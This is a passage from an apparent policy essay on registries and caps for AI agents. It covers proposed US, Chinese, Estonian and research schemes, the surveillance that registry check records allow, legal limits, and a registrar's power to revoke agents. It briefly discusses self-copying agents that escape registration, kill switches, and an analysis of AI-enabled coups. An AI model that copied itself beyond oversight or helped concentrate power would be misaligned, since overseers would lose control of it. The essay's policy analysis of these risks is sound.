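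The Chinese government has little reason to cap the number of agents, because the Opinions are meant to promote their use. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) explains that the Opinions carry out a national policy with a 2027 target of more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices, agents and similar applications. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) describes the approach as top-down, with 19 priority uses that include energy, courts and banking, and contrasts it with the bottom-up framework that Singapore issued in January.

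Geopolitechs also reports that many Chinese experts expect to control agents with quotas on computing power, limits on credit, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. These experts are concerned about runaway agents, not lost jobs. But if China wanted to limit job losses, a quota on computing power might let it do so without counting agents.

### Entries for agents and their copies

*Law at the Speed of AI*, by Natasha Blycha and six co-authors, comes much closer to the kind of registry that a cap would need. Its design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), responds to what the paper calls the legal attribution gap. Existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and that somebody gave it permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the permission was valid. An airline might confirm that one of Ruth's helpers has a working key and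 still not know whether Ruth has to pay if the helper books the wrong week.

AULA would register each AI system as a legal object and tie it to one or more identified legal persons. It would also cryptographically link the system to a "smart legal instrument", which sets out the agent's authority in a form that software can evaluate as the agent acts. Ruth's instrument, for example, might let her agent spend up to $500 on flights. The instrument could also include a clause that incorporates the legislation and court decisions that apply at that moment. The software would check the purchase against both the spending limit and the law as it happened, whereas a court would examine it months later.

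These checks could make AULA far more revealing than the FTC's registry. The design provides for governance records, and if they cover every check, they would form a log of Ruth's delegated activity under her legal name. AULA would also register data assets as well as AI systems, so the file in which Ruth's agent keeps her household accounts could, in principle, have its own entry.

Blycha and her co-authors define an AI agent broadly enough to include drones, vehicles, robots and weapons as well as software. The definition also covers an agent that another agent creates, including a copy of itself, and a system of several agents acting together. By that definition, Ruth's evening involved eleven agents, and the group arguably made a twelfth. This makes counting awkward, but a registry that followed the definition would have to add an entry each time an agent copied itself, and a cap on sub-agents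 requires that information. *How to Count AIs* instead registers a company and leaves the agents inside it uncounted.

The paper also comes closer than the Senate bill or the Chinese guidelines to the concern behind a cap. It predicts "broad economic instability" if companies keep deploying agents faster than states set legal limits for them, and if unregistered agents can copy themselves. It focuses on liability and property rights more than on lost jobs. But registering copies serves either purpose, and once every copy had an entry linked to an identified person, setting a maximum would be a small change to the software.

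Getting every agent into the registry would be much harder. Blycha and her co-authors argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, and they consider making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. But they also believe that most organisations already have unapproved agents at work, often without the directors' knowledge, and a company can't register agents it doesn't know about. Citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026, they add that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Such copies could run on private computers, where the registrar couldn't see them.

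Commercial pressure might close some of these gaps. The paper describes a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over attacks including the one on Hugging Face. It treats as unsettled whether companies should be liable for their agents' actions even when the companies were not careless. If courts or legislatures impose such strict liability, businesses will want insurance, and insurers may well refuse to cover agents they cannot identify. Registration could then become hard to avoid even if no law required it. But the pressure would be weakest on those with nothing to insure, such as fraudsters or people running agents at home.

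AULA would also allow much more precise revocation than the American bill, under which the FTC would have to remove a provider and all its customers together. The paper describes a "legal kill switch" that extinguishes an agent's authority, and whoever controlled it could stop Ruth's agent and leave her neighbour's running. It calls for an independent registry with a role for government, but its open questions include the registry's governance and a formal threat model, which is an account of who might attack or abuse a system and how. The danger to Ruth depends largely on these two questions, and it would be unwise to build the registry before settling them.

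### The distance from a complete registry

Estonia's bill for an agent code, at first one per person, is less ambitious than AULA but much closer to becoming law. Estonia already gives its residents digital identities, so it could easily stop anyone from enrolling twice. To turn the plan into a cap, parliament would have to make the code compulsory for anyone using an agent and require banks and other businesses to turn away agents without one. It would also have to decide whether one code could cover a thousand sub-agents.

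| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | What one entry stands for | What the registry would miss | What a cap would still need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (United States) | Bill in a Senate committee | A provider, or a person who runs their own agent | Individual agents and sub-agents, agents that use a browser as a person does, and activity away from the largest platforms | An entry for each agent, a link to its user and many more checking parties |
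| Implementation Opinions (China) | Policy guidelines that propose exploring registration | An agent, probably as a product | Users, and any agents that developers choose not to list | A duty to register, a rule for counting instances and a reversal of the policy on adoption |
| AULA | Proposal in a research paper | An agent with an identified legal person behind it, apparently including each copy | Agents that companies don't know they have, and copies on private computers | A law requiring registration, a maximum number and near-universal checking |
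| Agent code (Estonia) | Bill with cabinet approval | A link between a person and software that acts for them | Every agent whose user has not registered it | Compulsory registration, near-universal checking and a rule on sub-agents |

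## What registry records reveal about the people behind the agents

A registry could hold four layers of data: enrolment entries, records of the copies that agents start, records of each check by a business, and logs of what agents do. The AI AGENT Act would give the registrar little beyond enrolment data about companies, while AULA might come close to producing all four. Some layers would reveal a good deal about Ruth even if none included anything she wrote to her agent.

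### What each layer shows

An enrolment entry shows that Ruth uses agents, when she registered each one and perhaps on what device. That is about as revealing as a vehicle registration. The entry reveals more if she has to state a purpose, because an agent she registered last month to handle immigration applications suggests something about her household.

Records of copies show how many agents Ruth runs, and when. If she runs eleven one evening and one for the rest of the week, that suggests a large errand, but the records don't show what it was. Over a few months, the start times would probably show when she gets up, when she goes to bed and which weeks she spends away, unless her agents run on a schedule. Companies might mind this exposure even more. A law firm that starts 3,000 document-reading agents on a Sunday night has probably just taken on a big job. If the registrar collected only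 each person's daily peak number of agents, the records would leave out most of this detail.

Check records, which the registrar gets from live queries but not from signed certificates, show which businesses Ruth's agent deals with and when.

Activity logs are the most revealing layer, even with the messages deleted. Chan and colleagues describe logs that record each use of an outside tool, and others that cover an agent's reasoning or how it manages its memory. A log without any text might still show that Ruth's agent opened her calendar, searched a pharmacy's catalogue, compared two prices and paid $38. The company that runs the agent would normally keep these logs, but a regulator could demand them.

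The registrar would see even more if it had to certify that each agent was safe before admitting it. Testing the model alone would not be enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and memory. To vet Ruth's household agent properly, the registrar would have to look at her bills, her travel plans, any illness she had mentioned and every task she had set. It would have to repeat this whenever any of these changed, which for a household agent means most days. A cap doesn't require any of this, and a legislature could exempt personal agents from vetting. But once a country has an admissions procedure for agents, people will want to add a safety test to it.

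### One week of checks

Suppose that businesses do query the registry live, and that the registrar's file on Ruth's agent gains seven lines in one week.

| Time | Business that checked the agent |
|---|---|
| Monday, 19:42 | Trade union, regional office |
| Tuesday, 08:05 | Cancer clinic |
| Tuesday, 08:31 | Employment law firm |
| Wednesday, 12:10 | Bank |
| Thursday, 08:02 | Cancer clinic |
| Thursday, 20:15 | Employment law firm |
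| Friday, 07:50 | Bank |

A stranger who read the file would guess that Ruth has cancer, that her employer is treating her badly because of it and that she is worried about money, even though the file contains no messages, amounts or reasons. Most of the lines mean little alone, since plenty of people belong to unions and nearly everyone has a bank. The stranger would be guessing from the combination of lines and their order, with the law firm's line coming 26 minutes after the clinic's.

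This inference may also be wrong. Perhaps Ruth is arranging her mother's appointments, renewing her union membership and asking a lawyer to read the contract for a new job. A lender or security official who believed the inference would still act on it. An agent that runs errands for a whole household makes such mistakes more likely, because it puts several people's business under one name.

The registrar could also search by organization instead of by person, without suspecting anyone beforehand. For example, it could list every registry entry that the union's office checked on Monday evening. If members were using their agents to register for a strike meeting then, that would be a fairly good list of who planned to attend.

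Researchers have drawn similar inferences from real telephone records. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University built an app that collected the numbers, times and lengths, but not the content, of over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts from more than 800 volunteers. According to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016), the team inferred that one participant had a heart-rhythm disorder from calls to a cardiologist, a local drugstore and the hotline for a heart-monitoring device. Another participant's calls to a gun dealer and a manufacturer's support line pointed to a semi-automatic rifle. Repeated calls were also informative, and PBS's *Your phone metadata is more revealing than you think* describes a woman who called a Planned Parenthood clinic several times, then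 again two weeks later and a month after the first call.

Early results in Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2014) show that 57 per cent of participants had called a health service at least once, 40 per cent a financial service, 10 per cent a legal service and 8 per cent a religious organisation.

Researchers studying phone records first had to find out whose numbers the volunteers had called. CISAC's *NSA phone records yield private medical, financial and legal data* reports that 546 volunteers had called 33,688 different numbers, 18 per cent of which could be identified from public business directories. When the team added manual searches, it identified 82 per cent of the numbers it looked up, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016). A registrar could skip this work because each business would identify itself when it made a query.

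The researchers call their data "small and unrepresentative" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016), and the striking cases come from a small selection of the volunteers. These cases show that such records can expose some people badly, but they don't show how often a guess about a typical person would be right.

The team also estimated that one investigation could take in about 25,000 people under US rules at the time, which let intelligence analysts examine everyone within two steps of a suspect's phone. In a registry, one step from Ruth to her bank and another to the bank's customers could take in millions, so a limit on the number of steps would protect few people unless it excluded steps through large businesses.

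### Why agents are easier to watch than people

Chan and colleagues argued in 2024 that if agents replace people in a wide range of activities, information about agents may be "tantamount to information about the users". They added that agents may be easier to monitor than humans, because the companies that run them are central intermediaries.

Before she had an agent, Ruth would have telephoned the clinic, visited the lawyer and walked to the union meeting. Learning about all three would have required her phone records, someone to follow her and an informant at the meeting. Once she delegates these errands to the agent, they all go through one company's computers. She could avoid that company by running an open-weight model at home, but under a complete registry the clinic would still check her agent's entry, and she could not avoid the registrar by changing supplier.

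The more people delegate to their agents, the more registry records reveal about them. If someone's agent only books flights, the records reveal only her flights. But people will probably delegate whatever they find tedious, including dealing with clinics, lawyers and banks.

Chan and colleagues would still allow the data to be collected, but they would match collection to the risk of the activity and limit both how many records a party can see and how much detail those records contain. For example, a researcher might get only totals, and an inspector might get individual records without names. Anyone who wanted names would have to show a compelling need, persuade an independent adjudicator, or both. They also suggest data trusts, in which users' representatives decide who may use the records. These rules are sensible, but removing Ruth's name from individual records probably wouldn't be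 enough to hide who she is.

### Putting names back on nameless records

Card payments are a close parallel. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) examined three months of purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data contained no names or account numbers, only a code for each customer and the shop, day and price of each purchase. The researchers wanted to find out how many purchases an outsider would need to know about to identify one customer. In their example, an outsider knows that a man called Scott went to a bakery on 23 September and a restaurant on 24 September. If only one customer in the data did both, that customer is Scott, and the outsider can see all his other purchases in the data.

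They measure unicity, the share of customers who can be singled out by *p* of their purchases, picked at random. A customer counts if no one else in the data matches all of those purchases. When only the shop and day of four purchases were known, unicity was 90 per cent. Adding the rough price raised it by 22 per cent on average.

A check record has the same form as one of these purchases, minus the price. A colleague who knew of a few ordinary dealings by Ruth's agent, such as with the airline on one day and the gas company on another, might find her in a registry without names and then read about the clinic.

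Making the data coarser gave only limited protection. When the researchers grouped neighbouring shops into clusters of 350, widened each date to a 15-day window and kept only rough prices, four purchases singled out fewer than 15 per cent of people, but ten singled out more than 80 per cent. Phone location data follows a similar pattern. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) used 15 months of data on 1.5 million people and found that four points, each giving an hour and the nearest antenna, singled out 95 per cent of them. Uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the data's resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce uniqueness by only about a fifth.

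An outsider must already know the four points about a person to name them, so unicity does not measure how many people an outsider could name. Employers, relatives and former partners often know these points, though strangers usually don't.

Critics also objected that results from a million people may not hold for a whole country. One critic, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1 per cent of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye tested his method on three months of phone locations from a million people in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021). The method assumes that everyone in the full population is either unique or has exactly one double. Given a sample of 200,000 people and two known points, it predicted that 30 per cent of the full million would be unique, but the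 true figure was about 70 per cent.

Farzanehfar and colleagues instead used a model to estimate that four points would single out 93 per cent of 60 million people. Their lower bound was 22 per cent with four points and 87 per cent with five. Even 22 per cent of 60 million is about 13 million people. Registry checks may be less distinctive than locations, because millions of agents deal with the same few banks. But the checks Ruth would most want to hide, those with her clinic, law firm and union office, would stand out much more.

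A cap on agents per person could make this worse. If each of Ruth's five agents had an unrelated number, her checks would be split among five shorter histories. But enforcing a cap requires linking her entries, and the registrar could use that link to recombine the histories unless cryptography hid it.

Activity logs carry a newer risk because language models can identify people from their writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

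These people were easier to find than most because they had never tried to hide. The method works on prose, so the result does not show that people could be identified from a list of check times, but an agent's instructions and memory are mostly prose. Lermen and colleagues also tried their agent on partly redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which scientists discussed how they use AI. The researchers checked the results by hand and counted 9 correct identifications among the 33 scientists they tried. If a registrar published or leaked logs from 50 million people with the names removed, trying to identify all of them would cost $50 million to $200 million at these prices, which many governments could afford.

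### Whether people would behave differently

People who know such records exist may avoid doing things that would look bad in them, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Ruth might phone the union herself instead of sending her agent, or not contact it at all.

The Stanford telephone project provides some evidence that the effect can be weak. The volunteers had all chosen to install an app that sent their call records to researchers (Stanford CIS, 2014), but they still called Planned Parenthood clinics, specialist gun shops and, in 2 per cent of cases, adult establishments.

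That evidence is limited. The app recorded the calls people made, so it could not detect calls they avoided or made from another phone. People who volunteer for such a project are presumably less worried about privacy than most. They also had little to fear from two students, whereas a registrar could cut off their agents. A compulsory registry would probably make people more cautious than the app did, but we can't estimate how much more from this study.

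### What a register adds to the data companies already hold

Defenders of a registry could fairly reply that companies already have most of this information. Ruth's bank has records of her payments to the clinic, the lawyer and the union. The company that runs her agent may see the messages themselves, which the registrar would not. If she already trusts one large company with everything, the registrar may learn little from a list of checks that the company doesn't already know.

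However, Ruth can now divide her business between two banks and three agent providers, so that no company sees all of it. A registry with live checks would bring the records of her dealings together in one place. It would also record dealings that involve no payment, such as a first enquiry to a lawyer or a free appointment at a clinic. Ruth can also look for a provider that stores less data now. Chan and colleagues note that some cloud companies already let certain customers use language models without logging, but nobody could choose a registrar that kept no logs if the law required it to record every check.

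Google's Location History shows how much that choice can matter. The service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, and more than 500 million people had turned it on. American police began using geofence warrants to ask Google for everyone who had been near a crime scene. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google received its first such warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, Google moved the data onto users' own devices, and it told the Court that it can no longer answer these requests. A registrar with a legal duty to keep central records could not do the same. The growth in warrants also suggests how quickly the police might find uses for a searchable record of everyone's agents.

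Data protection law could partly limit the records a registry collects. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office explains in *Data protection and privacy risks* that organisations may process only the personal information they need for a stated purpose, and should not give an AI agent access to data merely because it might be useful later. If a registrar had to follow the same principle, it would struggle to justify live queries where a signed certificate would do. But a legislature could avoid this limit by stating a broader purpose, such as preventing fraud, for which long histories of checks might look necessary.

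The ICO also warns that agents may infer "special category" data, a legal class that includes health and union membership, even when their task doesn't involve it. A registrar that used AI agents to look for people evading the cap might therefore produce sensitive profiles that no one asked for.

### What the law lets the state see

In the United States, the main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which generally requires the police to get a warrant before searching for evidence. It is unclear whether reading Ruth's check records would count as a search. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A list of the businesses that checked Ruth's agent looks a lot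 like both kinds of record.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), however, the Court declined to apply the doctrine to seven days of location records from a phone company. It reasoned that such records reveal far more than bank records or dialled numbers, and that people do not really choose to share them, because they can hardly live without a phone. On June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie*, it extended this protection to two hours of Google's Location History. The government had argued that users had chosen to share their movements because Location History was optional. Justice Kagan, writing for five of the nine justices, replied that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". A sixth justice agreed with the result and three dissented.

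Chatrie, whom prosecutors had charged with robbing a credit union, may still lose his case. The U.S. Supreme Court decided only that the police had searched his data and left a lower court to decide whether their warrant was valid.

Ruth's lawyer could use this reasoning. A complete registry would reveal a great deal, and she would have even less choice about it than about carrying a phone, because the law would require it. But her check records do not show where she has been, and the Court has narrowed the third-party doctrine without overruling it, as the National Law Review explains. Some courts still apply the doctrine broadly. The lawyer Fallon cites Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, which held before *Chatrie* that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Such searches are arguably more revealing than a list of businesses.

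These cases also concern police who want records from a private company. If the registrar were a government agency, the state would already have Ruth's records, and the rules for sharing them with the police would depend heavily on the law that created the registry. Legislators should require a warrant in that law, whether a search begins with a suspect or with a union office.

The EU's Court of Justice has limited the collection of records as well as access to them. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store everyone's traffic and location data. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it ruled that member states could not order such blanket storage to fight crime, though it later allowed the practice for limited periods when a country faces a serious threat to national security. These rulings concern telecoms companies and would not automatically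 apply to an agent registry. But a compulsory record of every check on every resident's agents would be open to the same legal challenge, and Estonia, as an EU member, could expect one if it turned its agent code into a complete registry with live checks.

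## How control of the registry becomes control over people

A registrar that kept no record of what Ruth's agents do could still stop them from doing it. Warrant rules and storage limits restrict who may read about her, but they don't govern whether the registry confirms or rejects her agent when the airline checks its entry.

### What a registrar can do

A registrar's most obvious power is to refuse to register an agent. It might reject Ruth's application because she mistyped her date of birth, because her agent runs on a model with known security holes, or because an official dislikes her. If the registry is complete, no business that checks it will deal with her agent, whatever the reason for the rejection.

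A registrar can also set conditions for registering an agent. Some would be sensible, such as a spending limit for agents that handle money. Others would restrict what people can delegate to agents. For example, if every registered agent had to refuse to help with unlicensed demonstrations, agents would decline to book coaches for one, and the registrar would not need to revoke any registrations beforehand.

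If registrations are capped, the registrar also allocates the places. It could use a lottery, an auction, a queue or its own judgement of who needs an agent most. Judging need gives officials by far the most discretion.

Ranking agents or slowing them down is a subtler form of control. If the registry gave each agent a trust score, a landlord's software might consider only applicants whose agents scored above 80. The registrar could also take four seconds to confirm Ruth's agent and a tenth of a second to confirm her neighbour's, which would matter whenever a flat goes to whoever asks first. Ruth would probably never find out, and if she did, she would have no formal decision to appeal against.

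Revocation can apply to one person's agents or to a whole class, such as every agent that runs on a certain model. If criminals found a way to take over all the agents on one open-weight model, the registrar would be reckless to leave those agents connected to banks. But the same command could revoke every agent that writes to members of parliament, or the agents of all foreign residents. An order can also harm a group without naming it. For example, a ban on the cheapest model would mainly harm people who can't afford another.

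### Two weeks without an entry

Suppose the registrar revokes Ruth's agents on a Monday because its software has mistaken her for somebody who trades places illegally. That evening her gas payment fails. On Tuesday her bank, which checks agents before each transfer, stops the rest of her regular payments, even though the money is still in her account.

Ruth is also looking for a new job, and on Wednesday five employers' websites reject her agent's applications. Two of them accept applications typed by hand, but the deadline for both is Friday. On Thursday she has to renew a housing benefit. The office has a paper form, which it will post to her within ten working days. She tries to appeal against the revocation and finds that the appeals page requires a registered agent to log in for her. People building a website could easily make this mistake when nearly everyone has an agent.

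Nobody has charged Ruth with anything, and each business has followed the rules. By the second week she has a late fee, two missed applications and a gap in her benefit, and restoring her entry would not undo any of them.

How much a revocation hurts depends on what people can still do without an agent. A bank has good reason to staff its telephone lines while half its customers use them. Once 98 per cent use agents, it may keep one line with a two-hour queue. The same revocation therefore becomes harsher as agent use spreads, even if the law doesn't change.

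A legislature could require banks, large employers and public offices to let people deal with them without an agent, at the same prices and with the same deadlines. This may be the most useful protection, because it works even if the registrar is malicious. It would cost money, and Ruth would still be at a disadvantage against rivals whose agents send forty tailored applications a night. Her neighbour could also let his agent run her errands, unless the registrar forbade it, but under a cap he would have one agent fewer for himself.

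### Watching from the hub and blocking at the hub

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes both of these powers in international networks. Such networks tend to develop hubs, a few points through which most exchanges pass. A state with authority over a hub can learn what others are doing by reading what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"), and can deny others the use of the hub (the "chokepoint effect").

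Governments have used SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers, for both surveillance and exclusion. As Lawfare recounts, the United States used SWIFT data after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to find organisations funding terrorist groups. In 2012 the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks.

Farrell and Newman argue that businesses create hubs such as SWIFT for efficiency and unintentionally give governments a means of coercion. Users then find it hard to leave, since a rival network is of little use until most other users have moved too. A complete registry would be such a hub from its first day, because the law would require everyone to join and permit no rival.

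Farrell and Newman write about states coercing other states, so applying their terms to a registrar and its citizens extends their argument. But they also found that a country's own laws and institutions may allow one of the two powers and not the other, and this finding applies well to registries. For example, the United States could require internet companies to give it information, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand that other states be cut out of the network.

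In a registry, too, the power to block people can exist without the power to watch them. Signed certificates would keep the registrar from learning about Ruth's trip, but it could still refuse to sign her agent's next certificate.

### How scarcity turns a place into a favour

A registry with no cap on the total number of agents can admit everyone who meets its standards. A refusal then implies that something is wrong with the agent or its principal, and the registrar can reasonably be expected to say what it is. A cap removes that expectation, because the registrar has to turn away people who have done nothing wrong.

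Suppose a country's registry has 250 million places and receives 300 million acceptable applications, so the registrar must refuse 50 million. If it refused 1,000 of those for political reasons, they would make up one refusal in 50,000, and a court would have great difficulty finding them. A critic of the government who didn't get a place could not tell whether she was unlucky or had been refused for her criticism, and she might become more careful in either case.

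Registrations also expire, so anyone who got one as a favour will need the favour again. A shopkeeper whose thirty agents come up for review each spring has a reason all year to avoid annoying the reviewer, even if the reviewer has never threatened anyone.

Fixed criteria can limit officials' discretion. A lottery with published results leaves them little to decide, and a cap of five agents per person leaves even less, since everybody has a right to the same number. That is an advantage of a cap per principal over a national total. But exceptions would bring the discretion back. A family bakery might want thirty agents, and a deaf man might need a sixth to interpret his calls. Somebody would have to rule on each request, and most requests would come from the people who depend most on agents.

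In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to make broadcasters give airtime to people they had criticised, a rule it would not have allowed for newspapers. Its main reason was that radio frequencies are scarce. If the law limited the number of agents, a government could use the same argument to justify closer control over what they say. The obvious reply is that the legislature would have chosen to create this scarcity, whereas the limit on frequencies is physical.

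### Caps that bind only some

Armies, police forces and tax offices would probably ask for exemptions from a cap, and large firms would ask for generous allowances. Many of these requests would seem reasonable individually, but together they could change the balance of power between citizens and the institutions they deal with.

In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, each person has 20 agents, large firms run 200 million in total, and the government runs 20 million. The table compares an equal cap, which cuts everyone's agents by three-quarters, with a cap that applies only to citizens.

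| Agents in millions | Before the cap | Equal cap | State and large firms exempt | Exempt parties then double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Large firms | 200 | 50 | 200 | 400 |
| Government | 20 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Citizens' agents for each government agent | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Citizens' agents for each large-firm agent | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |

The equal cap doesn't change the ratios, but the unequal cap cuts citizens' advantage over the government to a quarter of what it was, even if the government adds no agents.

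These totals overstate the citizens' power, because citizens rarely act together. Suppose a newspaper's 40 employees can use 800 agents to read a ministry's contracts, while the ministry has 4,000 agents preparing its replies. If the cap then leaves the newspaper with 200 agents and exempts the ministry, the ministry's advantage grows from 5:1 to 20:1. The number of agents is only a rough measure of power, since ten excellent agents may outdo a thousand poor ones, but exempt institutions would probably have better models too.

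The extreme version of this worry is a seizure of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) observes that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replaced these people and obeyed one leader would remove that check. The danger grows if a few people have exclusive access to the strongest systems, which could help them plan, persuade and attack computer networks. The paper's analysis concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in such fields, not agents that do routine tasks such as paying household bills.

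A cap that exempts the state would make both conditions worse, because it would leave the official AI workforce intact and shrink the one available to journalists, opposition parties and anyone else who might notice a plot. By contrast, Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share advanced capabilities with several independent parties. They also estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Towards the upper end of that range, one exempt company's copies could outnumber the 250 million agents of all the citizens in the table.

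However, a cap on how many agents powerful people can control would help against coups. Davidson and colleagues want one such cap, a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A registry could help enforce it by showing how many agents each ministry and company controls, but only if the registry included the government's own agents and inspectors could refuse orders from the people they inspect.

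### Private registrars and approved agents

A country could leave registration to companies, or let certified providers register agents for their customers. Ministers would then no longer control registration, at least formally, but the largest providers could gain a say over who may compete with them.

Certification tends to favour firms that are already big. If it costs $500,000, a provider with ten million customers pays five cents per customer, while a new one with 5,000 customers pays $100. A cap on places adds another advantage, because established firms would already hold most of them when a newcomer applied.

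Chan and colleagues warn that if useful services turned away agents from uncertified providers, people would face strong pressure to use an agent from a certified one, whether or not it suited them. Their example is someone who needs an agent that works in a language with few speakers. Users could also end up with approved agents that log far more than they should, either because the government demands it or because of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator. If there were only a few approved providers, a fault in one would also affect a large part of the country.

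They suggest milder arrangements. Services could require identifiers only where the risk is high, as with laboratories that handle pathogens, and the rules could cover businesses before private individuals. Free software could let people attach a valid identifier to an agent they run themselves. Courts could consider an agent's missing safeguards when deciding who must pay for harm, so that businesses would not have to refuse the agent. None of these arrangements would enforce a cap, because they all let some uncounted agents do business.

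Users may also have fewer rights against a private registrar. The US Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a company could remove Ruth under its terms of service without a hearing. Officials might then be tempted to get a company to do what they could not do themselves. But the Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that a regulator may not coerce the firms it supervises into punishing a group for its views. Ruth would still have to prove the coercion, which is difficult if it happened by phone.

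### A regulator the president can dismiss

The AI AGENT Act would give the FTC control of its registry of providers. When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it allowed presidents to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any of these. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that she was told her service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities.

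On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the dismissal was lawful and that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners in this way. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to him. Goodman concludes that parts of Senator Warner's bill may now assume too much independence, "especially the registration requirement". A president who wanted a provider deregistered could dismiss commissioners until the remaining ones agreed.

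The ruling would make it hard to create a new independent registrar. On the same day, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new agency for AI agents would lack.

Congress still has other tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) mentions procedural rules, a minimum number of members present and supermajority votes. If a registrar had five seats, with at most three for the president's party, and needed four votes to deregister anyone, the president's party could not do it alone. The rule would have to count all five seats, filled or not. Otherwise, the president could dismiss the minority members and leave his own party with a supermajority of those who remained. The Congressional Research Service also notes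 that such rules can stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all, which would be a serious drawback for a registrar facing a swarm of hostile agents. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring fewer votes for a suspension that lapses after a few days.

### Canada's frozen bank accounts

Canada has shown how quickly a democratic government can make businesses cut people off from their services. In February 2022, protesters against Covid rules blocked border crossings and filled the centre of Ottawa with trucks. The government declared a public order emergency, and on February 15 it issued the *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (Justice Canada, 2022). The order required banks, insurers, crowdfunding platforms and payment companies to stop all dealings with any "designated person".

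That meant anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in activities the government had just prohibited. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal later observed that the prohibitions applied even to people who gave food or water to peaceful protesters. The order also covered anyone acting on a designated person's behalf. Its drafters were presumably thinking of relatives and accountants, but a similar clause in a law on AI agents would stop Ruth from borrowing her neighbour's agent.

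Financial firms had to keep checking whether they held a designated person's property, and nobody could sue them for complying. The police gave them some names. According to the RCMP's *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022), the list covered "influencers" in the Ottawa protest and the owners or drivers of vehicles that stayed, and it never included donors. The court found that the police advised the firms to "leverage the news" and consult social media to find the remaining names.

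Finance officials told Canada's Parliament that firms froze about 280 accounts, credit cards and other products, worth about C$8 million. Bankers told the House of Commons that the vast majority of customers noticed nothing and that banks unfroze accounts promptly once the police told them to. Every account frozen under the order was open again by February 24, according to ministerial testimony on openparliament.ca.

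Although the episode was short and small, and the government faced a real crisis, it shows how blocking changes behaviour. The finance minister said that the way to get an account back was to "stop being part of the blockade and occupation". In a question recorded on openparliament.ca, the opposition asked what help existed for people caught by accident. The order offered none, since it had no procedure for challenging a designation. It also made no exception for joint accounts, so a protester's spouse could lose access too. The government argued in court that such an exception would have made the order easy to evade.

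A trial judge ruled against the government in January 2024, and the appeal court did the same in January 2026. The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026), its summary of the ruling, states that the government had no reasonable grounds for declaring the emergency and so exceeded its legal authority. The court also found that the ban on assemblies violated freedom of expression. It said the order had "effectively deputized" the banks, and found that making them pass customers' details to the police without a warrant was an unreasonable search.

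But the judges did not consider the freeze itself a search or seizure, because that part of Canada's Charter protects privacy, not the use of property. They did not decide whether freezing accounts without any procedure violated due process, because the two men before them whose accounts had been frozen had not raised the issue. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the right to privacy stopped the government from using the banks to watch people, but not from using them to block people. Privacy rights could likewise limit a registrar's surveillance without limiting its power to block.

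The docket for the Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) shows that the court agreed on October 22, 2026 to hear the government's appeal. Deadlines for written arguments run until May 2027, more than five years after a freeze that lasted nine days at most. A ruling may deter the next government, but it comes too late to help anyone who couldn't pay a bill during the freeze.

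A registry would make such a measure easier to carry out. Canadian banks had to work out for themselves who was a designated person, which caused mistakes, confusion and delays. A registrar could mark 280 people, or 280,000, with one change to a database, and every party that checks the registry would refuse their agents within minutes. This would probably affect fewer people by mistake, so a government might use it more readily.

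### How far hearings and constitutional rights would reach

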